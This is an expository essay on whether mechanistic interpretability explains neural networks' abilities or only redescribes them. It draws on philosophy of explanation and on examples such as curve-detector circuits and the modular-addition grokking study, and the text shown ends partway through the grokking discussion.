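# Does mechanistic interpretability explain what a model can do, or only redescribe it?

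## What is a model's competence, and what do interpretability researchers find inside the model?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a trained neural network produce its behaviour. Researchers sometimes find structure that looks like a rule, such as a procedure for adding numbers or for making a verb agree with its subject. Such a finding might explain why the network can do what it does, or it might only redescribe that ability, restating it in new words without explaining what produces it.

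### How a network acquires a procedure that nobody wrote

A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic units, or "neurons". Each unit takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. Suppose a unit receives the numbers 2 and 3, its weights are 0.5 and −1, and its function turns any negative sum into zero. The sum is −2, so the unit outputs 0. If the second weight were 1, it would output 4. The units' outputs are called the network's activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

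Training sets a model's weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a language model as taking a stretch of text and assigning a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. A loss function converts the prediction into a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that token is "are", the loss is about 0.69 when the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 0.11 when the model gave it 0.9. An optimisation algorithm shifts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over millions or billions of examples. Chatbot developers then train the model further on sample conversations and human rankings of answers.

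No one writes down how a model should find the subject of a sentence or carry a digit. Developers design the training process, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The training objective does not reveal the learned procedure either. Some sceptics argue that because a language model was trained to predict the next token, that is all it does. Millière and Buckner reject this inference, partly because later training adds other objectives, and partly because an objective that shaped a system does not completely describe what the system does.

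### Performance, competence and capability

Linguists test language models with fragments such as "The keys to the cabinet", after which English requires "are", not "is". The singular noun "cabinet" comes just before the verb as a distraction. A model's performance is what it outputs on particular occasions like this one. Its competence is its ability to reliably meet a standard of correctness, here English grammar, over an open-ended range of cases.

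Performance is evidence of competence, but it can make a model look more or less competent than it is. A model that matched every verb to the nearest noun would get "The keys are" right and "The keys to the cabinet are" wrong, so a test made of short sentences would overstate its competence. A model might also fail a test for reasons unrelated to grammar. Better experiments can rule out some of these explanations. Millière and Buckner cite work by Ahuja and colleagues (2025) on models whose training text always had subject and verb side by side. These models still chose the right verb in new sentences where many words separated the two, which a nearest-noun rule would not predict.

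Noam Chomsky, the linguist who introduced the distinction between competence and performance, used "competence" in a different sense. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), he defined it as the speaker-hearer's knowledge of the language and contrasted it with the actual use of language in concrete situations. Memory limits, distractions and slips of the tongue also affect that use, so competence is only one of the factors behind performance. The linguist has to infer from performance the system of rules that the speaker has mastered and uses. Cognitive science largely kept this meaning. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), which discusses language models in particular, gives the common definition of competence as the internal knowledge that underlies a capacity. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, goes further and defines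 it as "the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a given capacity".

That last wording risks circularity. If competence is defined as the inner thing that explains a capacity, then saying that a system performs well because of its competence, in Chomsky's sense, is close to saying that it performs well because of whatever makes it perform well. Chomsky's linguistics avoids this problem insofar as it states particular rules, which can turn out to be wrong. Yet he also insisted that a grammar is not a model of a speaker or a hearer. It assigns structures to sentences but doesn't describe how anyone would produce one. Similarly, a researcher who reports that a network "has internalised the rule of agreement" has yet to explain the network's behaviour, because someone still has to describe what inside the network produces it.

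Some accounts define an ability without referring to inner knowledge, as engineers who want to improve a model often do. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items. A single failed item does not count as a missing capability, because the failure might come from ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) offer a conditional analysis instead. Roughly, a model has the capability to do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks, and much of their work goes into replacing it with something that evaluators can apply to a language model. The two accounts can give different results when no question in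 a test gets a model to attempt the task. The observed pattern is then one of failure, but the model might still reliably succeed if it tried. Neither definition requires any particular inner structure, which is an advantage for the present question because discovering such structure can then add something that the definition did not already assume.

Much of the dispute about what models can do relies on comparing them with people, but Firestone cautions that a difference in behaviour may reflect a difference in the conditions under which the two have to answer. Image classifiers, for example, make the seemingly inhuman mistake of confidently labelling certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", but they had to pick from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone gave people the same kind of restricted choice, people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.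 Other differences remain when the test is fair. Kim and colleagues trained nine image networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance on a task that people find trivial. (These results date from 2020 or earlier and are weak evidence about current systems.) *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* also describes a bias called "anthropofabulation", in which critics score machines against an inflated picture of human competence.

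Models with equal scores may not use the same procedure. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise elephants by their hide more than by their shape, and others that identify fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Someone who looked only at a model's behaviour would not notice its reliance on fingers until it was tested on a fish photo with no fingers in it.

### Looking inside: features, circuits and the basic methods

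A feature is a property of the input or the task that a network encodes in its activations, often as a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of many activations. In the cabinet sentence, the relevant feature is whether the subject is plural, and the combination might be high for "keys" and low for "key". Yetman (2025) notes in *Representation in large language models* that some researchers use "feature" for the internal pattern and others use it for the property that the pattern stands for.

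To look for a feature by probing, researchers record a network's activations on many sentences and train a small classifier to predict from them, for example, whether each sentence's subject is singular or plural. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may never use it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recall that poorly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones.

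Researchers test whether the network uses the information through interventions, in which they change its internal state or weights and observe how the output changes. The bluntest intervention is ablation, in which they delete a component, or erase one kind of information from the activations, and see what the model does worse. In a study discussed by Millière and Buckner, Lasri and colleagues (2022) erased information about grammatical number and found that the model became worse at agreement.

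Activation patching is more selective. A researcher runs the model on "The key to the cabinet", saves the activations at one location, then runs it on "The keys to the cabinet" and writes the saved values into the same location. If this makes the model more likely to choose "is", its choice of verb depends on the activations at that location. According to *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), Meng and colleagues used a similar intervention to find activations that are critical when a model recalls a fact.

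A circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out a particular task. A circuit for subject–verb agreement might include an attention head, a part that moves information from one word's position to another's. This head would carry the subject's number (singular or plural) forward to where the verb will go, and later units would raise the probability of plural verbs. Researchers usually test whether the circuit on its own closely reproduces the full model's performance on the task. Millière and Buckner credit Marks and colleagues (2024) with finding interpretable circuits for subject–verb agreement in real language models.

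One obstacle is that single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. A neuron active for plural subjects may also be active for dates, for example. To get around this, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the first network's activations from a long list of candidate features, only a few of which may be active at once. They hope one feature will correspond to "plural subject" and nothing else. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers were using the technique to extract features from models with billions of parameters. It still depends on the assumption that networks encode features as sparse, roughly linear combinations, and Saphra and Wiegreffe stress that its results need the same causal checks as a probe's.

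### What "mechanistic" means

The word "mechanistic" does not settle whether the field explains what a model can do, even though mechanisms are often used to explain things. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in a series of posts that began in March 2020, when he and his co-authors were at OpenAI. Most interpretability work on images at the time highlighted the pixels that mattered to a classification. Scepticism about this method was growing, and Olah wanted a name that would distinguish the study of circuits from it. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

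Saphra and Wiegreffe find four current uses of the term "mechanistic interpretability". The narrow technical use covers only research that identifies causal mechanisms between a network's input and its output. The broad technical use covers any description of a model's internals. The other two uses are cultural. One refers to the work of a particular research community, many of whose members came to the subject through AI safety, and the other refers to the whole field of interpretability. Some researchers want a stricter definition than any of these, which would require an explanation to trace the complete causal path from input to output.

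Under the stricter demand, even well-known results need further explanation. Induction heads are attention heads that help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding an earlier "A" and attending to what came after it. An account of the complete path would also explain how the network recognises the repeating pattern and how attending to the earlier "B" leads to the prediction.

Researchers are still trying to define mechanistic interpretability, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that there is no agreed formal definition. Sharkey and colleagues reserve the term for work on the mechanisms behind generalisation, which aims to learn how a model solves a whole class of problems rather than why it made one decision. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a mechanistic explanation as a description of internal variables and causal pathways that is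 localised, compositional, predictive on new examples and testable by interventions. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) requires an interpretation to approximate the model's internal computation as well as its input-output behaviour. Readers therefore have to examine a specific claim to judge whether it explains anything, because the label "mechanistic" gives little indication.

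### "The model adds because it contains an addition circuit"

Take this sentence as a specimen. Researchers have described something like an addition circuit in small networks, so the example is not far-fetched.

A defender would first reply that the sentence could have been false. A network can give correct sums by storing the answers it saw in training, and researchers can look inside it to check whether it does. The sentence also abbreviates a longer account of which components read the two numbers, what they compute from them and how later layers turn the result into an answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) cites such an account for a different task. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands a drink to someone, a language model supplies "Mary". Some components detect that one name has occurred twice, others suppress that name, and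 others copy the name that remains. None of these steps is itself an ability to find the right recipient, so the account breaks that ability down into simpler operations rather than merely renaming it.

The defender can also argue that if the model uses the same structure in thousands of sums, that structure explains all of them together, including sums nobody has tried yet. Yetman makes a similar case with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. We can explain how a squirrel keeps reaching a bird feeder by citing the goals and spatial layout it represents, or by describing the physical details of each attempt, but the physical explanation changes every time the conditions do.

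A doubter may ask how researchers knew that a part of the network was the *addition* circuit. Often they know because removing it spoils addition and keeping it preserves addition. In that case, "it contains an addition circuit" means little more than "it contains the part that it needs in order to add". This is close to the old joke that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep. Yetman, though not a doubter, quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's related complaint that calling something a representation is vacuous if every causal intermediary between a network's input and its output counts as one. A defender can fairly reply that researchers have done more than rename the ability if they can describe the components purely by what they do to their inputs, without the word "addition", and it follows from that description that the network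 will output sums. I think the doubter's objection stands where researchers have a location and a label but no such description.

The doubter has two further complaints that this reply does not answer. First, describing a finished circuit does not explain why training produced it, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* acknowledges that the field has generally put describing learned mechanisms ahead of explaining how and why they form. Second, competence at addition means getting sums right, but a description of components tells us only which outputs they produce. A circuit that always returned 5 for 2 + 2 could be described just as exactly, and its components would not show that 5 was a mistake.

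## When does describing how something works explain what it can do?

In a mock medical examination in Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), doctors ask a candidate why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it has a "dormitive virtue" whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and they applaud and admit him to the profession. Philosophers still use the phrase for explanations that explain nothing, but they disagree about what is wrong with the candidate's answer. The claim that a model adds because it contains an addition circuit may have some of the faults they identify, but not all.

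### What is wrong with a dormitive virtue

The most common complaint about explanations of what something can do is that they are circular. An explanation has to bring in some fact other than the one it explains. If "opium has a dormitive virtue" only means that opium reliably makes people sleep, it doesn't explain why opium does so. In *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, the philosopher Elanor Taylor finds this complaint in several seventeenth-century writers. Joseph Glanvill called such an answer "an empty dry return to the Question". John Locke observed that explaining digestion by a digestive faculty amounts to saying that something able to digest digests.

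The candidate could reply that the virtue is a real ingredient of opium, distinct from the pattern of patients falling asleep. His answer would then be mysterious instead of circular, because all anyone knows about this ingredient is that it makes people sleep. Nicolas Malebranche complained that philosophers who reasoned this way gave fire a separate faculty for each of its effects, such as drying and hardening things. Interpretability researchers could do the same if they credited a network with an addition circuit, an agreement circuit and a rhyming circuit, but knew only which task each one performs.

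Another complaint is that the answer leaves out the causes. Taylor quotes a better answer from the philosopher Jennifer McKitrick, who says that opium contains alkaloids such as morphine, which resemble peptides the body makes and bind to opiate receptors in the brain. This answer could easily have been wrong, and it suggests further tests. For example, a drug that blocks those receptors should stop opium from working.

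Taylor does not think these complaints settle the matter. On her account, an explanation succeeds if it reports something the outcome depends on, and if that kind of dependence suits the context of the question. Suppose someone says that Laura fell asleep faster than Sarah because only Laura had taken opium, which has a dormitive virtue. This at least directs attention to the opium and away from the bedroom. Some metaphysicians go further and treat dispositions as basic properties of the world. Alexander Bird, for example, says there is no ten-ton sphere of uranium because uranium is disposed to chain-react and explode before it could reach that weight. Taylor leaves open whether anything about opium supports an explanation of this sort. If something does, the candidate's mistake was to give a metaphysician's answer in a clinic, where people usually want to know the mechanism.

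Saying that a model contains an addition circuit can be useful in the same limited way. Some chatbots do arithmetic by sending the numbers to a calculator program, so knowing about the circuit helps someone work out whether a chatbot's sums come from the network or from the calculator. It explains almost nothing about how the network gets from 27 and 35 to 62.

### Breaking an ability into simpler ones

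In *Functional Analysis* (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins described a way to explain how a system can do something complex. The analyst breaks the ability down into simpler ones and shows how the system exercises them in an organised way to produce the whole. *Revisiting the mechanism sketch argument* notes that Cummins later called the organised set of simpler abilities a "program", and that functional analysis is the generally accepted view of how cognitive psychology explains things.

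To add 27 and 35 by the school method, a child recalls that 7 + 5 is 12, writes down the 2, carries the 1, recalls that 2 + 3 is 5 and counts up one more to 6. Recalling single-digit sums, writing digits down and carrying are each a much smaller ability than adding numbers of any length, but done in the right order they make up that ability.

By Cummins's standard, an analysis explains more when the component abilities are much simpler than the whole ability and different in kind from it, and when more of the whole ability comes from how the components are organised. Explaining opium's effect by its dormitive virtue fails completely, because the single component has the same ability as the opium. Saying that a network can add because one part adds small numbers and another adds large ones also fails, though less obviously. Each part has a narrower ability than the whole network, but how it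 adds still has to be explained.

Citing a general law doesn't explain a capability either. Cummins, in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"* (2000), criticised the once-standard view that explaining something means bringing it under a law of nature. He argued that many of psychology's laws are effects that themselves need explaining. In the McGurk effect, for example, people who hear "ba" while watching a mouth form "ga" often report hearing "da". Citing the effect doesn't explain why a listener heard "da", because the effect is just the tendency to hear it. Similarly, researchers who find that a network gets nearly every three-digit sum right can use that finding to predict its next answer, but not to explain it.

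Functional analysis also answers an old objection to theories that put an agent inside the head. If people see because an inner viewer watches pictures in the brain, the viewer's own sight still needs explaining, and adding another viewer inside the first only postpones the problem. In *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation* (1968), Jerry Fodor imagined a little man in the head who ties shoes by following a book of instructions. He argued that such a theory is harmless if the instructions eventually come down to elementary operations, which the nervous system carries out without further instructions. Daniel Dennett made a similar argument in *Brainstorms* (1978). A theorist may begin with clever inner agents, as long as he then replaces each with a committee of stupider ones, and repeats this until the remaining jobs are simple enough for a machine. The explanation is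 empty if a remaining agent still needs the ability being explained.

Breaking a neural network's ability into simpler and simpler jobs always ends at multiplying, adding and applying a fixed function. A single unit adds activations, but it can't read "27" and "35" and answer "62". Researchers may lack an account of the intermediate jobs that connect the arithmetic of single units to the ability of the whole network.

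A plausible way of dividing a task into simpler parts may not be the way a system actually does it. The addition method taught in school shows how a system could add, but a particular network might add quite differently, and we can't find out which method it uses just by thinking about addition.

### Finding the parts that do the work

For this reason, mechanists in the philosophy of science want an explanation to describe the system's actual parts. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) gives protein synthesis as an example. The entities include ribosomes and messenger RNA, and the activities include binding and the movement of the RNA within the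 ribosome. The process starts when the RNA binds and finishes when the ribosome releases a new protein. An explanation has to identify these entities and activities without leaving gaps.

Craver then contrasted models that explain a phenomenon with models that only "save" it, meaning that they reproduce it accurately. For example, a 10,000-entry table of the sums of every two numbers from 0 to 99 would match the outputs of any network that added those numbers perfectly, but its entries need not correspond to anything inside the network. Craver also warned about filler terms such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which can seem to describe an activity when they only mark where a description should go. "This attention head processes the carry" could be a discovery or a filler, depending on whether anyone can say what the head does to its inputs.

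Neural networks may not be mechanisms in this sense. They usually run as matrix operations on general-purpose chips, with no physical part for each neuron, and Craver's standard allows no missing structural details. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), Rabiza accepts that networks fall short of a strict version of this standard, but replies that an analysis of a network can still be a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately omits some of the structure. It is reasonable to omit the chips, because the same computation could run on many kinds of hardware and voltages rarely matter to someone who wants to know why a model made a mistake. These reasons don't justify omitting part of the computation itself, such as by labelling a box in the sketch "adds the numbers" without showing how the network adds them.

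James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) adds the requirement that an explanation show how the outcome would have differed under different conditions. Interpretability researchers are unusually well placed to meet this requirement. Suppose they think one component holds the carried 1 in 27 + 35. If they change its value to 0 and leave everything else alone, the network should answer 52. If they write a 1 into the same place while the network works on 21 + 34, it should answer 65 instead of 55.

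A weak explanation can also meet Woodward's requirement to some degree. Laura would have stayed awake longer if she had taken a sugar pill, so opium makes a difference to her sleep. Similarly, the network would have added incorrectly if researchers had deleted the "addition circuit". Each statement lets us answer one question about what would have happened, whereas an account of how the network carries digits lets us predict a particular wrong answer for each of thousands of sums.

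David Marr's *Vision* (1982) helps locate what is missing from the sentence about the addition circuit. Marr distinguished three levels of description for an information-processing system, using a cash register as one example. The computational level describes what the register computes and why that is the right thing to compute. It adds, because addition fits how shops combine prices. The algorithmic level describes how the register represents numbers and the steps it follows, such as adding decimal digits from right to left and carrying. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps.

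Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, place a network's matrix multiplications and the hardware that performs them at Marr's implementation level, which researchers already understand essentially completely in formal terms. "The model adds because it contains an addition circuit" names a computation and points to some of the weights that implement it, but omits the algorithm, which is what someone asking how the network adds wants to know.

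### A circuit that researchers rebuilt by hand

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms. Researchers would divide a network's behaviour into sub-functions (decomposition), find the parts that perform them (localisation) and, where possible, rebuild the system from what they have learned.

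Describing how a model works differs from explaining its decisions one at a time. The image model CLIP, for instance, would classify an apple as a phone if the apple had a paper label reading "phone" on it. A method that highlights the influential parts of the picture would pick out the label without showing why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that responded both to images and to written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict.

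Chris Olah and his colleagues' main example is a circuit for detecting curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. For each neuron in the early layers, they generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible, and they sorted the neurons into families by what they seemed to detect. Then they traced the connections backwards from the curve detectors. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters, but a short description covers it. The first units respond to edges at particular angles, later units combine these responses into lines and rough curves, and the curve detectors combine those.

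The team also tested a rival explanation, that the neurons detected certain familiar curved objects rather than curves in general. In artificial images, the neurons responded to curves of any colour, whether or not the shape was filled. Finally, one team member followed the description to set the weights of a blank network by hand, and the resulting curve detectors responded to the same images in much the same way as the trained ones.

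This account does well by the standards above. Detecting an edge is simpler than detecting a curve, the parts are real, and nobody could have set the weights by hand from the instruction "detect curves". The hand-built version alone would not prove that InceptionV1 works the same way, since two different circuits might respond alike, but the team had derived its description from InceptionV1's trained weights. The account's main limit is that it explains only curve detection, one early step in recognising images, and leaves most of the classifier's competence unexplained.

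### Do networks contain their own explanations?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a definition that would tell mechanistic interpretability apart from other ways of explaining a model. Its explanations must be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable:

- *Model-level* explanations concern the neural network alone and not the larger software system, which may include prompts, tools or several models.
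- *Ontic* explanations mention only things that really exist. If someone says that the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed a pen off the desk, the causes come in the right order but one of them isn't real.
- *Causal-mechanistic* explanations follow the process from cause to effect without gaps. "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" fails, because it cites a law and leaves out the vibrating atoms that move further apart.
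- *Falsifiable* explanations are ones that evidence could show to be wrong.

The sentence about the addition circuit can meet three of these criteria. It is about the network, it can refer to real weights, and it would be false if the network had memorised its answers. It isn't causal-mechanistic, because it doesn't describe any step of the computation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi base the definition on a bolder claim that trained networks already contain explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract. They call the ideal explanation the "ur-explanation", meaning the computations over learned representations that lead from the input to the output. A researcher's account is more "explanatorily faithful" the more closely its intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer. The table with 10,000 sums would not qualify, because it matches only the outputs.

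Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt Hilary Putnam's defence of scientific realism, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They reason that the success of networks on new data would be just as miraculous if nothing inside them corresponded to the structure of the world. They then apply the argument to a researcher's account of a network. If the account predicts the activations well at every layer, and the activations behave as representations should under intervention, it would be a strange coincidence for the account not to roughly match what the network computes.

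Erasmus and colleagues discuss a view, which Craver has defended, that explanations are the causes themselves rather than descriptions of them. On this view, every network, like anything else that has effects, contains its own explanation simply by existing. Erasmus and colleagues object that people who call for explainable AI want an explanation that a researcher can give them, and usually one that they can understand.

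Explanatory faithfulness has a similar problem. A complete printout of a network's calculations for 27 + 35 matches every activation exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that such a trace is always available and even amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output for that input. They deny that it is a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. Brevity alone is not enough either, since "it adds" is about as short as an account can be but leaves out the intermediate steps. An explanation has to be much shorter than the printout and still describe those steps correctly. Compact proofs, which use an account of a model's workings to shorten a proof of its accuracy, are one way to test for both at once.

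The appeal to miracles also supports less than Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude from it. A network's success on new cases is evidence that something in it tracks the task, but that something may be a shortcut, as when image models identified fish partly by the fishermen's fingers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that some networks memorise answers or rely on faulty heuristics. They also conclude that a network's ur-explanation is unique, but success cannot show this if two different accounts predict the activations equally well. The argument is more convincing for researchers' accounts than for networks, because an account that correctly predicts the results of new interventions has passed a test it could have failed.

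### Where a study can stop too early

Neuroscientists met many of these difficulties first. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use that history in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* to distinguish claims that researchers often conflate. The paper argues from selected cases, which give good reason to take these distinctions seriously, but it does not test whether studies that follow its principles produce better predictions.

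Researchers who use probes already distinguish between information a system contains and information it uses. They can read the category of a seen object from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people will categorise the object. Language models can also encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require. Similarly, a probe might detect from a network's activations whether a sum involves carrying. But the digits being added, such as 7 and 5, already determine this, so any network that preserves the digits also preserves that information in some form. A researcher who concludes from the probe alone that the network "knows when to carry" has only restated that it gets such sums right.

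Interventions can show that a component is causally relevant, but Hu and colleagues distinguish this from showing its causal role, meaning what it does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing a certain brain region disrupts singing at once, while permanent damage to it causes problems that later disappear. The sudden silencing had disturbed other regions that depend on the silenced one. Similarly, when researchers delete attention heads from a language model, later components partly compensate, to a degree that varies from input to input. The drop in the model's score therefore reflects both the missing heads' contribution and the rest of the network's reaction.

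Researchers are most likely to redescribe a model rather than explain it when they name its parts. Suppose that deleting a head makes the model fail at sums that involve carrying, and researchers name it the "carry head". The name implies that the head does the carrying, but the experiment shows only that the model needs the head for these sums. Deleting a head that kept track of which digit belonged in which column might produce the same result. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to state what operation they think the head performs and predict what blocking it should and shouldn't change. If the head passes on the carried 1, blocking it in 27 + 35 should change the answer from 62 to 52. If it keeps track of columns, blocking it should produce different errors.

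Even a correct list of roles leaves out how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on mice by Li and colleagues (2016). Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons on both sides of a motor area in its brain become active. Each side might maintain the plan by itself, or the two might rely on each other. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period before the movement. Either side could evidently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which neither result alone would have shown. Similarly, a network that adds numbers might compute the carry in two places. Deleting either one would then have little effect, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

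A study can reasonably stop before it has explained a whole mechanism. Hu and colleagues do not expect a single study to settle every question or to take the questions in a fixed order. A researcher who reports only that deleting an attention head ruins sums with carrying has accurately described part of a mechanism. The report becomes a redescription when the researcher uses the name of the ability to fill in the part that nobody has worked out.

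They also recommend checking how far a finding depends on the method and the model. Activation patching results can change with how researchers corrupt the input and score the effect. In some language models, a circuit's algorithm stays much the same as training continues, while the components that carry it out change. The claim "this head passes on the carried 1" could then be true in one week of training and false in the next, even though the network was still adding in the same way.

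## What does the best-understood case, modular addition, explain?

To show that an ability can really be explained, researchers most often cite a small network that learned modular addition. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) worked out how the network's weights produce its answers and tested that account with interventions. Later studies confirmed some parts of the account and disputed others.

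### The task and the late jump

In modular addition, the count starts again from zero at a fixed number, much as hours do on a clock. A three-hour meeting that begins at 10 o'clock ends at 1, because 13 is one more than 12. Nanda and colleagues used 113 in place of 12, so 60 + 70 is 130 − 113, or 17. The numbers run from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible pairs to add.

They trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on 30% of the pairs and tested it on the rest. It had four attention heads followed by 512 neurons. Each number was a separate symbol with no digits, so the network could not use the school method of adding columns and carrying. Nothing in the symbol for 60 showed that it came after 59. For each pair, the network gave a score, or "logit", to each of the 113 possible answers, and the one with the highest score counted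 as its answer.

The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late, sudden generalisation "grokking". Stored answers could explain the network's performance before the jump, but not its later success on nearly 9,000 pairs that were not in its training data.

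### Adding numbers by adding angles

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network represents numbers as angles. The numbers 0 to 112 can be spaced evenly around a circle, about 3.2 degrees apart. Turning by the angle for 60 and then by the angle for 70 goes once around the circle and on to 17, because a full turn is equivalent to subtracting 113.

The network uses several circles, each with its own frequency, *k*. The frequency is the number of times you go around the circle while counting from 0 up to 113. At *k* = 1, neighbouring numbers sit side by side. At *k* = 50, each step is about 159 degrees, so 1 lies almost opposite 0. If *w* stands for 2π*k*/113, the number *a* has the angle *wa*, and the algorithm has four steps:

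1. The network replaces *a* and *b* with their coordinates on the circle: cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply and combine these coordinates. By a standard trigonometric identity, cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) equals cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)). A similar identity gives sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)).
3. For each candidate *c*, the output weights combine those two values with cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*), which gives cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)).
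4. The network adds up the results from all its circles. Apart from the weight each frequency receives, the score of *c* is the sum of cos(2π*k*(*a*+*b*−*c*)/113) over the frequencies *k*.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. At any of these frequencies, the angle is a whole number of turns only when *a*+*b*−*c* is a multiple of 113, so only the right answer scores 1. For 60 + 70 and the candidate 17, *a*+*b*−*c* is 113, so 17 scores 1 at every frequency. For the candidate 16, *a*+*b*−*c* is 114, and the score depends heavily on the frequency.

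| Candidate for 60 + 70 | Score at *k* = 1 | Score at *k* = 50 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.998 | −0.935 | 0.063 |
| 78 | −0.969 | 0.998 | 0.030 |
| 8 | 0.877 | 0.994 | 1.871 |

With *k* = 1 alone, 17 would score less than 0.002 higher than 16, and a tiny error elsewhere in the network could reverse the order. Using *k* = 50 alone would have the same problem, because 78 is right next to 17 on that circle. With both frequencies, 16 and 78 score well below 17, but 8 is fairly near 17 on both circles, so its score is still close.

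Adding frequencies widens the gap between the correct answer, 17, and the other candidates. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The candidate 9 scores 0.998 at *k* = 14 but −0.990 at *k* = 35. The candidate 1 scores above 0.96 at both, but *k* = 52 lowers its total. If all five frequencies counted equally, 17 would total 5 and 16 about −2.

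### Evidence that the network works this way

Nanda and colleagues first noticed the waves when they applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the activations that represent each number as it enters the network. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present to any real extent, and later parts of the network used five of those. The activity of individual attention heads and neurons also rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed.

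They then checked the intermediate steps. The output weights use the neurons' activations almost entirely along ten directions, two for each frequency. If the explanation is right, the activations along these directions should follow cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)). Those formulas accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation. The formula in step 4 accounted for 95% of the variation in the final scores.

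Interventions on the network gave stronger evidence. The table shows its loss, or prediction penalty, after several of them. Spreading probability evenly over all 113 candidates would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas built from a single frequency | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
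| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove only the ten directions | 5.27 |

The loss is close to zero in all of the first four rows, so the differences among them are tiny. But removing the ten directions makes the network worse than uniform guessing, while removing everything else slightly improves it. Four more networks, trained in the same way from different random starting weights, showed the same contrast but used different sets of three or four frequencies. The algorithm is therefore a better guide to a new network of this kind than a list of the first network's frequencies.

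The account is still an approximation. The other 79 neurons did not fit a single-frequency formula well, and a simplified network that does better than the original is not doing exactly the same computation. The leftover activity seems to be noise that training did not fully remove.

### What happened before the jump

Knowing the final algorithm allowed Nanda and colleagues to look for it earlier in training, when accuracy gave no sign of it. They defined two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when the scores contain only the five key frequencies. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are missing. Together, the measures divided training into three phases:

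- *Memorisation* (up to about 1,400 passes through the data): excluded loss fell along with training loss. The network was learning the training pairs without the five frequencies.
- *Circuit formation* (about 1,400 to 9,400): excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was coming to rely on the five frequencies. Its ordinary training and test losses hardly moved.
- *Cleanup* (about 9,400 to 14,000): the network shed the memorised answers, and test loss suddenly dropped.

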